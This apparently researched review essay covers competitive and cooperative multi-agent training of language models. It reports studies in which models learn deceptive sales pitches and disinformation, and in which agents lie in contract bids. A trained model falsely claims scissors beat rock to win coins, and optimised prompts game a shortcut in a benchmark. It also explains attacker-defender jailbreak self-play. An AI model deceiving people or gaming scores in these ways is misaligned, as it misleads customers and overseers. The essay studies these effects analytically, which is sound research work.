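A trained model described a watch's case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another example, a post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of the reported 78.

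The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look steeper and tidier than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different training runs of Llama. The run with the 14.0% rise gained 5.9 points in contests won, while the run that gained 6.3 points had a 5.7% rise in deception. The increases in deception are also relative to a low starting point, so the 14.0% rise means about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23. That difference is too small to support much of a conclusion. The strongest single result is Qwen's on social media, where deceptive posts nearly tripled, from about 17 to 49 in 1,024.

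By contrast, Llama won more social media contests after training while making fewer false claims in its posts. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. The models improved at least as much at winning, and misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Apparently the models learned what the particular audience liked, which only sometimes included false claims.

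The simulated audience predicted human preferences reasonably well. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But the simulated customers saw only the messages, so they could not catch invented details. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, which might weaken the effect.

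### Deception without any training

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied competition without changing any model's weights. Its agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. A client, played by GPT-4o, chooses between the bids without seeing the profiles. After a session, the agent reviews the transcript and the outcome, draws a lesson and rewrites its own instructions. It does this once. A second copy of GPT-4o, which can see the profiles, counts the false claims.

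Six models took part, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. When the instructions did not mention deception, the averages across the six were as follows:

| | Before reflection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing a falsehood | 48% | 63% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |

In Ying and colleagues' experiments, agents lied in nearly nine sessions out of ten before adapting to competition, although the researchers conclude that deception emerges as agents adapt. The agents' success rate then rose about sixfold, while the number of false claims rose by a tenth. The lies may have become more convincing, or the agents may have learned to write better bids in other ways, and these averages can't distinguish between the two explanations. The agents' written reflections show that some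 of the lying was deliberate, with Gemini explicitly choosing to deceive in 80% of turns.

Ying and colleagues also told some agents to reflect with honesty in mind and others to look for ways to mislead. Agents could win with either kind of guidance, and honesty-guided Gemini won every contract in its original scenarios. The researchers then tested strategies developed in one scenario in nine new ones, where unadapted agents won 11% to 22% of contracts. Deception-guided Qwen and Gemini won all their contracts, while honesty-guided Qwen won 67%. This suggests a misleading pitch is easier to reuse, perhaps because an honest one has to fit the facts of each case.

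The honesty-guided agents were not very honest, however. Under honesty guidance, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with roughly 3.7 for agents without guidance, although the guided agents made theirs in fewer turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher figure as extra rhetorical effort, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims. The comparison is therefore between two styles of persuasion that both involved lying, and it shows little about how a truthful bidder would do.

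### Why these studies do not isolate competition

In both studies, the competitors mislead the audience or client who picks the winner rather than their rival. The contest between the two sellers is constant-sum, since one gets the sale and the other doesn't. It stops being constant-sum once the customer is included, because a customer who buys a misdescribed product suffers a loss that isn't counted in either seller's reward. A monopolist paid for each sale would have the same incentive to exaggerate.

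A test could isolate the effect of rivalry by training one model on head-to-head choices, as in *Moloch's Bargain*, and another on the same audience's ratings of each message on its own. If both became equally deceptive, the cause would be the reward for persuasion. El and Zou did not run this comparison. In their experiment, neither message could affect the other, so the model could not learn to damage an opponent.

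*Evolving Deception* is further from a test of training because its agents kept only a revised set of instructions, and deleting those instructions restores the original model. The experiment shows what existing models do when they reason about how to win. It would matter for training if developers then rewarded the winning bids. Neither study includes a game with another payoff rule, so neither can show that a constant-sum reward produces more deception than an individual one.

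Liao and colleagues' models made false statements less often as they trained on Deal or No Deal, where a misunderstanding left both players with nothing. In the sales contests, a false claim carried no penalty unless it put the customer off. Deception increased where it helped models win and decreased where it got in the way, a pattern that fits all three experiments better than a general effect of competition does.

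### Attackers that make defenders safer

A contest can also reward the behaviour developers want. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one model to play both sides of a safety test. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to fool the defender, and the defender answers. Each side can reason privately before it writes. A separate classifier then labels the result. The defender scores for avoiding harmful content, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker wins when the defender gets these wrong, so a defender that refuses everything will lose whenever the request is harmless.

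A zero-sum game is appealing here because it gives a guarantee about the worst case. If the judge gives a plain refusal a score of zero, the defender can secure zero on every prompt by always refusing, so its equilibrium score v is at least zero. If the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt, with a negative score, the attacker could gain by sending that prompt every time and pushing the defender's average below v. By definition, neither player can gain by changing strategy at equilibrium, so every answer there must be safe, at least according to the judge.

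Training does not get that far, but it helps. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it cut the success rate of adversarial prompts in the WildJailbreak test from 74.2% to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for a version trained only as a defender on a fixed set of attacks. The model still answered 96.9% of disguised but harmless requests, down from 99.2%. X-Teaming, an adaptive attack in which an AI planner pursues its goal over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

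An evolving opponent also made the attacks more varied. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained only the attacker against a fixed defender, it used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

When training included no extra examples of normal helpful answers, the method lowered the model's win rate on a test of general instruction-following from 36.9% to 21.0%. The contest was probably not the cause, since a model trained only as a defender dropped almost as far, to 22.5%. Adding the examples raised the win rate to 38.1%.

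Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object that such games are not truly zero-sum. Their own method, AdvGame, gives the attacker a different goal. The following scores illustrate the objection for a harmful request (AdvGame itself uses a judge that compares two answers and picks the better one):

| Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker if zero-sum | Attacker in AdvGame |
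|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, related information | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| The harmful content | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Gibberish | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Under the zero-sum rule, the attacker can win by confusing the defender until it writes nonsense. This is easier than extracting harmful content and teaches the defender little about real misuse. In AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful request only if the defender complies, and on a harmless one only if the defender deflects it. This makes the game mixed-motive, because the players have opposing interests in the answer's content but both lose if it is nonsense.

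How far this objection applies to Self-RedTeam depends on how its judge classifies nonsense. On a harmless request, the defender gets full marks for any answer that is neither harmful nor a refusal. If the judge put nonsense in that category, the attacker would gain nothing from causing it. Self-RedTeam's safety guarantee covers a simplified, zero-sum game, but the reward used in training is not exactly zero-sum. Both sides earn extra for following the required format, and the attacker earns extra for keeping the meaning of the original request, so the total varies from game to game.

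Paulus and colleagues also use separate networks for the two roles. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that sharing one network can confuse the two objectives, for instance by making the attacker start refusing to attack. With separate networks, a developer can release the defender and keep the attacker for testing other models. They report that AdvGame's defender became both more helpful and harder to attack.

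The worry about shared networks applies to competitive self-play in general. A model that plays every role learns how to win in each, and developers release the whole network. Self-RedTeam's safety benchmarks tested the model as a defender, and it improved in that role. Those scores do not measure how readily the same network would go back to attacking if a user's prompt resembled the attacker's instructions.

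### Spite remains untested

None of these six projects reports a test for spite. Their evaluations measured reasoning, winning, false claims or resistance to attack. Negotiations in the strictly competitive version of Deal or No Deal broke down because of how the game scored a failed deal, so they aren't a test for spite either. As noted earlier, two-player constant-sum games don't by themselves select for spite.

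The populist rhetoric in El and Zou's election task is the closest thing to hostility in the results. After training with text feedback, the share of messages flagged as populist rose from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. It also rose with the second audience. One message changed from praising a candidate as a defender of the Constitution to attacking the "radical progressive left". Voters preferred the new message, so the model gave up nothing by writing it, and an ordinary desire to win explains the change. It could still be an early sign of a more hostile character, but El and Zou did not check whether the trained models were more hostile in other conversations.

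A first test would need fairly few resources. Liu and colleagues have released SPIRAL's code, and training a 4-billion-parameter model takes about 25 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Researchers could give the model the choices between finished deals proposed earlier, both before and after training. They should start from a model that already follows instructions. Otherwise, as in Truth and Deception, a change in its choices might only mean that it has learned how to answer the question.

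## What mixed-motive training teaches

In a mixed-motive game, both players can gain from cooperating, but agents that each train on their own payoff usually learn to defect. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) credits Sandholm and Crites with first showing this in 1996, using two simple learning programs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues found in 2018 that policy-gradient updates, the kind developers now use on language models, lead to the same result. Several later methods change the outcome, but the agents they produce differ greatly in how they treat defectors and partners who never defect.

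### Learning to defect

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied games where agents have to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. In Gathering, two agents move around a grid collecting apples worth 1 point each. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent leaves all the apples to the shooter. After 40 million training steps, the agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and much less when apples were plentiful.

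In the game Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the set distance was longer.

Neither game rewarded an agent for its co-player's loss. Agents in Gathering shot each other to get apples, and rarely did so when apples were easy to get. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, caring about the future makes cooperation easier to sustain, because a defector loses its partner's later cooperation. In Gathering, shooting delays an agent's reward, so a patient agent has more reason to shoot.

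### How language models lose their cooperative habits

Language models start with social habits that small networks lack. Most of the models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), for instance, contributed roughly a fair share to their group even when the group faced no risk. Piche and colleagues tested whether habits like these survive ordinary reinforcement learning, using three two-player games of ten rounds each.

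One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. In the prompt, the actions were labeled A and B, and the game's name never appeared. In Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, both players can see all the values, and they always value at least one kind of item differently.

Trust-and-Split adds messages and private information. Each player gets a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other player values each at 1 point. Each player sends one message, and then both claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims.

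The player with the losing hand faces the dilemma in this game. If that player claims nothing, the partner can take all ten coins, worth 100 points. If both claim ten, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to the partner and 5 to the player with the losing hand. By being greedy, that player therefore gains 5 points and the partner loses 50. Each player holds the winning hand half the time on average, so two players who always leave the coins to whoever has the winning hand average 50 points each per round, while two greedy players average 27.5.

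Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by self-play, rewarding each agent for its own payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began by earning more than greedy players would, then drifted down to their level. In the other two games, the Qwen models did better than greedy players for a while before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight from poor play to greedy play. The trained agents in Trust-and-Split truthfully told each other which hand they held, then both claimed every coin. They may have stayed honest because lying gains nothing against a partner that will claim everything anyway.

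Piche and colleagues found that a model learned to lie when lying increased its payoff. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to earn more than its opponent, and the gap kept widening. When it held scissors and its opponent held rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and spent its reasoning on arithmetic. The same training also worked against GPT-5 nano, a closed model, after about 150 steps, although cost limited this test to a single run.

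Both opponents were 2025 models running at low reasoning effort, and they could not learn from being cheated. Stronger models might not be deceived. The experiment is better evidence about the learner. Its payoff rose when deception worked, which led it to find a form of deception that nobody had suggested.

### Advantage Alignment

Ordinary updates give an agent no credit for changing what its co-player does. Opponent shaping is the general name for methods that supply this credit. Duque and colleagues developed one called Advantage Alignment for small networks, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. It replaces agent 1's advantage at turn t with

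A\*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ · (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) · A²ₜ, summed over all earlier turns k < t

where A¹ and A² are the two agents' ordinary advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has done so far, and recent turns count most.

The added term follows from the assumption that the co-player chooses an action more often the more long-term reward it brings. That reward depends partly on how agent 1 responds. Agent 1 can therefore encourage actions that help it by treating the co-player well afterward, and discourage harmful ones by treating the co-player badly.

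Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +2 for its co-player, and βγ is 0.5. If agent 1's past advantages sum to +2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 2 = +1, so training makes cooperation more likely. If they sum to −2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 × (−2) × 2 = −3, so training discourages cooperation more strongly than the ordinary update would. In effect, the agent's reward-sharing weight is positive after good treatment and negative after bad treatment.

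Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA, the 2018 method that needs too much compute for language models, adds a term of much the same form as Advantage Alignment's. Advantage Alignment doesn't simulate the co-player's next update, so it needs little more compute than ordinary training. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the small networks they trained with it learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

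The language models learned something similar. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with their own copies and with a player that always cooperates. Against a player that always defects, they lost only the first round. The other two games gave these average points per round over eight training runs:

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
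| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment v. cooperator | 134.0 v. 102.7 | 44.9 v. 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment v. greedy agent | 82.0 v. 86.5 | 26.2 v. 30.0 |
| Cooperator v. greedy agent | 68.3 v. 141.7 | 17.5 v. 50.6 |

In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy agents followed fixed scripts. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so Piche and colleagues used trained models instead. The greedy agents had trained on their own payoffs, and the cooperators on the sum of both players' payoffs.

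In Trust-and-Split, a greedy agent earns 30.0 when paired with an Advantage Alignment agent, while two Advantage Alignment agents paired together earn 41.6 each, so greed is a poor response to this strategy. When Piche and colleagues trained a new model on its own payoff against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, it learned to cooperate with them. The same selfish training had produced the model that lied in the GPT-OSS-120B experiment, so the different result was due to the partner.

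Prompting worked less well than training. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the other two games. Piche and colleagues also had agents play half their training games against older copies of themselves. Without the copies, agents in Split No-Comm became greedy. When the researchers kept the copies but removed the added term, agents became greedy in every run of every game.

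The method is also fragile. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues applied the Trust-and-Split settings to another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs ended in malformed text. A large β causes a different problem, because an agent can increase the added term by making its own advantages negative, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Duque and colleagues also proved that the added term vanishes at any equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the method can steer agents away from it while they are learning but does nothing to move a pair already there.

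Another limit is that the formula uses the co-player's advantages during training. A developer has these when it trains both agents, but not when the co-player belongs to another company. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, let an agent estimate its co-player's interests by imagining itself in the other seat. Let Q(s, a, b) be the long-run reward an agent expects in situation s when it plays a and its co-player plays b. The agent then maximises

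Q(s, a, b) + α · Q(s, b̂, a)

where b̂ is its prediction of how the co-player will respond to a, and α weights the co-player's interests. Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives a second policy that works against the co-player, and the agent switches to it when the co-player stops cooperating. The estimate makes sense only if both players have the same actions and similar incentives. In small two-player games, a single agent of this kind induced cooperation in ordinary learners that would otherwise have defected.

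In larger groups, it is harder to punish only the partner who defected. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out a version of Advantage Alignment for several players that multiplies every co-player's advantage by the same measure of how well the agent has been doing. When one partner has exploited the agent, training therefore reinforces actions that hurt all its partners. Morri and colleagues kept to two players partly because only the other player could then be responsible for a defection.

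Both methods sometimes reward an agent for its co-player's loss. The aim is deterrence, and in the games that Piche and colleagues show, the trained agent resumed cooperating once its partner did. A final round would be a useful test for spite, because punishment there cannot influence the partner. An agent that gave up points to punish in that round would seem to want the punishment for its own sake.

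Agents can also use shaping selfishly. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models learned to influence how their co-players trained. They steered co-players into being exploited in the standard prisoner's dilemma, but guided them to outcomes that were good for both in some other games, including a modified prisoner's dilemma.

### Why summed rewards leave agents open to exploitation

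Rewarding each agent for the two players' combined points is the simplest way to get cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, models trained this way averaged 49.9 points with copies of themselves, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents they averaged 17.5, less than a greedy agent gets against another greedy agent.

Adding greedy partners to the training would not solve this. Suppose the greedy partner holds the winning hand and claims all ten coins. The total is 100 points if the model claims nothing and 55 if it also claims ten. The summed reward is therefore higher when the model gives way, however often its partner has taken advantage of it. Duque and colleagues found the same in their own negotiation game, where agents trained on summed rewards never learned to retaliate.

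Their largest experiment used Commons Harvest, a video game in which seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played with two agents that overharvest. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a baseline agent trained to exploit scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored 0.94 with individual rewards and 0.39 with summed rewards. When the five held back, most of the benefit went to the other two. Duque and colleagues tested the best of ten training runs, so these scores do not show how reliably each method works.

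### Rewarding a moral rule

A developer can also reward the conduct itself. Tennant and colleagues did this with their "deontological" reward, a penalty of 3 points whenever the model defected against a player that had cooperated in the previous round. Their combined reward added the model's own points, including 4 for defecting alone. (Under every rule, an answer other than the two allowed actions cost 6 points.)

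The combined reward works out as follows:

| Co-player's last move | Co-player's current move | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperates | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperated | Defects | 0 | −2 |
| Defected | Cooperates | 3 | 4 |
| Defected | Defects | 0 | 1 |

With the penalty, the single-round reward is highest when a player copies the co-player's last move, cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. When both players do this, they keep repeating the pattern they started with. This may be why the model trained on the combined reward against tit-for-tat cooperated and defected about equally often, though it rarely defected against a cooperator.

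The other rewards gave clearer results. When rewarded only for its own points, the model learned to defect against tit-for-tat, even though tit-for-tat would have answered steady cooperation with cooperation. With the deontological reward alone, it kept the rule nearly 100% of the time. It also came to prefer cooperation in general during training, although the reward did not depend on how it treated defectors. When rewarded for the sum of both players' points, it learned to cooperate.

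Tennant and colleagues trained models for 1,000 updates, switching from selfish to moral rewards halfway through. Cooperation did not rise as high during training as it did in models trained only on moral rewards, but in later tests the two groups played much like each other.

Tennant and colleagues tested transfer with four other payoff tables, using new action names and a co-player that moved at random. The deontological models were best at following their own rule. They almost never defected against a cooperator, and mostly defected against a defector. The models trained on the sum of both players' payoffs kept cooperating whatever the payoffs were, even with a table that gave both players 4 for defecting together and 1 for cooperating together. A model that had learned to maximise the joint total would have defected there, so these models had apparently learned to pick the cooperative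 action instead.

When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two action names used in training, the selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked worse, because each kept choosing the name it had learned to choose. Reversing the order of both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. The successful transfer tests kept the cooperative action first, so they cannot distinguish a moral rule from a preference for a position in the table.

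The models chose much the same way when a prompt described the payoffs in words as when it showed them in a table. Their choices moved closer to random when the prompt gave no payoffs. One such prompt replaced the game with a decision whether to help a flatmate clean the house. Models trained on moral rewards still leaned towards cooperation, and the selfish model leaned towards defection. Tennant and colleagues also gave the models prompts that mentioned a game and the co-player's last move but no payoffs. The selfish model again defected against cooperators more often than chance, which could mean that its selfishness had generalised or that it had learned to prefer the second action. Of the four accounts of what a model can learn, most of this evidence favours a narrow habit, perhaps with a weak broader tendency.

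### Training against many kinds of partner

All the methods so far change the reward or the update. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, changed only the co-players. Their agents, built by Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, were small recurrent networks that played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and trained on their own payoffs. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed players with randomly drawn strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of player they faced.

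These agents learned to cooperate with each other. They learned to defect when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed players, and also when the researchers kept the fixed players but told each agent who its co-player was. Varied co-players led to cooperation only when the agents had to work out from the play whom they were facing.

Weis and colleagues traced this to a process that begins when an agent meets many unknown strategies and learns to adapt within a game. The agent identifies its co-player from the co-player's moves and settles on the best reply. This leaves it open to extortion, in which the co-player rewards it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gain.

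The payoffs in the game were 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for its victim. Suppose an extortionist cooperates 60% of the time after its co-player cooperates, and never cooperates after its co-player defects. A co-player that always cooperates averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points per round. One that always defects gets nothing after the first round, so an adaptive co-player will learn to cooperate. The extortionist then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. In the experiments, agents trained against a frozen adaptive player learned to extort it.

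In the final stage, Weis and colleagues set two extortionists against each other. Both could adapt, and each pushed the other to cooperate more. Cooperation rose within each game, and the training updates then reinforced it. This mechanism is weaker when players know whom they are facing, because an agent that recognises another learner from the start need not adapt to its moves.

The agents here cooperated because they put pressure on each other, so they defected heavily against fixed players that did not respond to their moves in a tit-for-tat-like way. In the final stage, some pairs trained with a standard algorithm cooperated at first but later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

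Meulemans, a co-author, told VentureBeat that developers could reproduce these dynamics with standard algorithms such as GRPO and a mix of co-players with different prompts, fine-tuning or policies. The experiments did not include language models, although the article describes the trained agents that way. The closest evidence from language models is discouraging. When Piche and colleagues removed the Advantage Alignment term but kept older copies of the model as opponents, every run became greedy. However, older copies of one model offer a narrow range of opponents, and few of them may reward cooperation. A fair test would pair a language model with fixed partners that use a wide range of strategies, without telling it which partner it had.

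### Telling the resulting traits apart

Most of these agents can achieve mutual cooperation with a suitable partner, so a high joint score is weak evidence of which trait an agent has. Testing the agent with partners that behave in extreme ways gives better evidence.

| Training | With a partner that always cooperates | With a partner that always defects | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Exploits it | Defects | Exploitation |
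| Summed payoffs | Cooperates | Keeps cooperating | Unconditional cooperation |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperates but takes some advantage | Stops cooperating | Conditional cooperation |
| Penalty for defecting against a cooperator | Cooperates | Mostly defects | Rule-following |
| Own payoff, varied unknown partners | Exploits it once recognised | Defects | Conditional cooperation, mainly with partners that respond |

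An agent's behavior toward a partner that always cooperates is more revealing than its behavior toward a defector, since nearly everyone agrees that an agent should protect itself from a defector. In Split No-Comm, an Advantage Alignment agent and a cooperator would each average 127.5 points if both always left each item to whoever valued it more. Instead, the Advantage Alignment agent took 134.0 points, a gain of 6.5, and left the cooperator with 102.7, a loss of almost 25. Self-interest easily explains this, because a partner that never retaliates gives the agent no reason to hold back.

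An agent that cooperates only under threat of retaliation would be a poor choice for dealing with trusting people, or with simple software that cannot respond. The deontological reward solves this problem by penalising defection against a cooperator even when the cooperator would never retaliate. It also needs less information than a summed reward. Tennant and colleagues point out that a developer only has to observe the co-player's last move and need not know its payoffs. However, somebody has to decide in advance which actions count as defection, and the model may learn to avoid the actions with that label without learning the principle behind it.

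Unconditional cooperation can also be useful among agents that one developer trains and controls, where exploitation may be a minor risk. Summed rewards gave the highest joint score in Trust-and-Split. The risk of exploitation grows when an unconditional cooperator meets outsiders or when one of its partners has learned to be greedy.

### What small matrix games leave out

A common objection to this research is that a choice between two labelled actions has little in common with writing software or negotiating a contract. Leibo and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2017, saying that real cooperation takes place over time, comes in degrees and requires skills that an agent may not have. To show that this matters, they built payoff tables from what cooperative and aggressive agents earned against one another in their two games. Both games contained prisoner's dilemmas, so a matrix-game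 model would treat them alike.

In the game Gathering, larger neural networks made agents more aggressive, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, whereas in Wolfpack they made agents more cooperative, because coordinating a hunt is harder than hunting alone. More capable agents may therefore become more or less cooperative depending on which behaviour takes more skill, and a payoff table doesn't show which one does.

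*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies a case where helping takes several steps. Two agents each have to choose among options, one of which is secretly unsafe. To find out which of its partner's options is unsafe, an agent must pay a fee and give up the chance to earn a reward on a question of its own. It then has to post a warning, which the partner has to use.

In one version, scripted partners did their part and Malenfant varied the helper's share of the team bonus. With a fee of 0.10, helping was profitable for the helper only if its share exceeded 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol started helping almost exactly where it became profitable. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the cases where helping was unprofitable, and Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both correctly identified the more profitable choice every time. The results of matrix-game training could therefore depend on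 whether a model knows the payoffs or on whether it acts on them.

Malenfant then automatically optimized the models' prompts for the game's score. The team success of one model, Muse Spark 1.1, rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which its agents paid to help each other fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents no longer needed to help each other because the new prompts exploited a pattern in the game, where the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. A two-by-two game has no such shortcut, because the only way to earn the reward for mutual cooperation is to cooperate.

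The objection weakens the case for the remedies more than the case for the default result. Selfish training led to defection or greed in payoff tables and in negotiations with free-form messages, and scarce apples led to aggression in a simulated world. The evidence for cooperative training in richer settings is more limited and comes mainly from Trust-and-Split, where the language model sent one message per round, and Commons Harvest, where the agents were not language models.

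Richer settings also make the reward harder to specify. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on games such as Avalon, in which players with hidden roles argue and vote. The models became good at inferring roles and predicting decisions, and they learned to sway other players' votes in tasks where the reward explicitly captured that effect. Advantage Alignment likewise needs a payoff for every party at every turn. A prisoner's dilemma defines these payoffs, but in a shared code repository somebody would have to decide how much one agent's change had harmed another.

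## What common-payoff training teaches about teamwork

With a shared reward, every agent in the repository earns the same score for the finished software, so the developer doesn't have to work out which agents harmed others. No agent can gain at another's expense, so none has a reason to mislead a partner or withhold useful information. But a single score doesn't show which agents contributed to it, and partners who learn together may develop habits that only work with each other.

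### Credit for an idle agent

Suppose two agents, A and B, repair a program. Both earn 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. A always works, while B works in half of the attempts and otherwise does nothing. The team succeeds 80% of the time when both work and 60% when only A does, so the average reward is 0.7. With that average as the baseline, every action gets an advantage of +0.3 after a success and −0.7 after a failure.

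| | Successes (+0.3) | Failures (−0.7) | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B works** | 80% | 20% | +0.1 |
| **B does nothing** | 60% | 40% | −0.1 |

Over enough attempts, training teaches B to work. But when B does nothing, A still succeeds 60% of the time, and each of those successes reinforces doing nothing. The signal is also noisy. If B works in eight of the 16 attempts in a batch, there is more than a one-in-four chance that the team succeeds at least as often in the eight attempts where B is idle.

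Noise averages out in larger batches, but a beginner's mistakes can cause a more lasting problem. Suppose B's early edits often break A's code, so the team succeeds only 50% of the time when both work. The average reward is then 0.55, so working has an advantage of −0.05 and idling has an advantage of +0.05. B learns to stay idle and never gets the practice that would have made it useful. The review *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this the lazy-agent problem and traces it to work by Sunehag and colleagues in 2017.

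Language models can develop the same fault. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a problem and the other carries out the reasoning, and measured how much each agent's steps changed the reasoning that followed. The agents' contributions were more uneven in the trained pair than in an untrained pair, and the trained reasoning agent contributed much less than the planner. Prompts that discouraged trivial replies reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

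One remedy is to give each agent the difference between the team's reward and what the team would have received without that agent. In the example, B would get exactly zero whenever it did nothing and 0.2 on average when it worked. B cannot change how the team would have done without it, so this is a valid baseline, and the payoffs remain common. However, it is difficult to find out how the team would have done. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) does so with little computation for agents that see a scene from different viewpoints and describe it to a listener. A frozen model scores the full set of messages, then scores it again with one speaker's message removed.

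This difference can be misleading when two agents make the same discovery, because removing either one changes nothing and both get zero. Shapley credit handles duplicates by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have been assembled. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a group searching documents for contradictions. Two members report the same true finding, and a third makes only false claims. A shared reward gives all three the same amount. A reward for each member's own success gives the first two full credit each for the same finding. Shapley credit splits the credit between them and penalizes the third for its errors.

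Some of these rules also change the payoff structure. If each member is rewarded only for its own success, the reward-sharing weight drops from +1 to 0, and members gain nothing by helping a colleague. Shapley credit creates a milder conflict, because a member who repeats a colleague's finding takes half of that colleague's credit for it, even though the team gains nothing. A developer who adopts individual credit to stop agents from idling may therefore give them a reason to compete.

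### One advantage for a whole organisation

Zarov and colleagues tested how far training can go without crediting individual agents. Their model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and plays both the chief executive and the specialists, who share files and a message board. The researchers trained it on 147 environments, most of which reward partial progress, and stopped each attempt at a time limit that rose from two hours to just over five. The limit gave the agents a reason to work in parallel, since a slow team would earn less before time ran out.

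The single shared advantage was enough for the model to learn. Its average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 updates. Each update used at least 200 groups of 16 attempts, which would average out much of the noise in the two-agent example. Zarov and colleagues warn that the method may not scale to hundreds of agents, because long tasks, large teams and varied environments all make the signal noisier. *s³* (2026), another recent system, also uses a shared advantage. It applies the team's advantage to every message, action and piece of private reasoning, and compares each team only with separate teams that attempted the same problem.

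Nobody assigned the specialists' roles in advance, and the way Avalon's organisations divided their work changed during training:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead engineers among hires for building software | 1% | 11% |
| Organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work | 40% | 67% |
| Plans that divided the code by component | 71% | 36% |
| Plans with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers | 22% | 49% |
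| Teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help another | 10% | nearly 60% |

The lead engineers did little managing in the usual sense. They made twice as many tool calls that produced work as the other specialists, and spent 6.5% of their calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the others. The other specialists read their lead's work and built on it.

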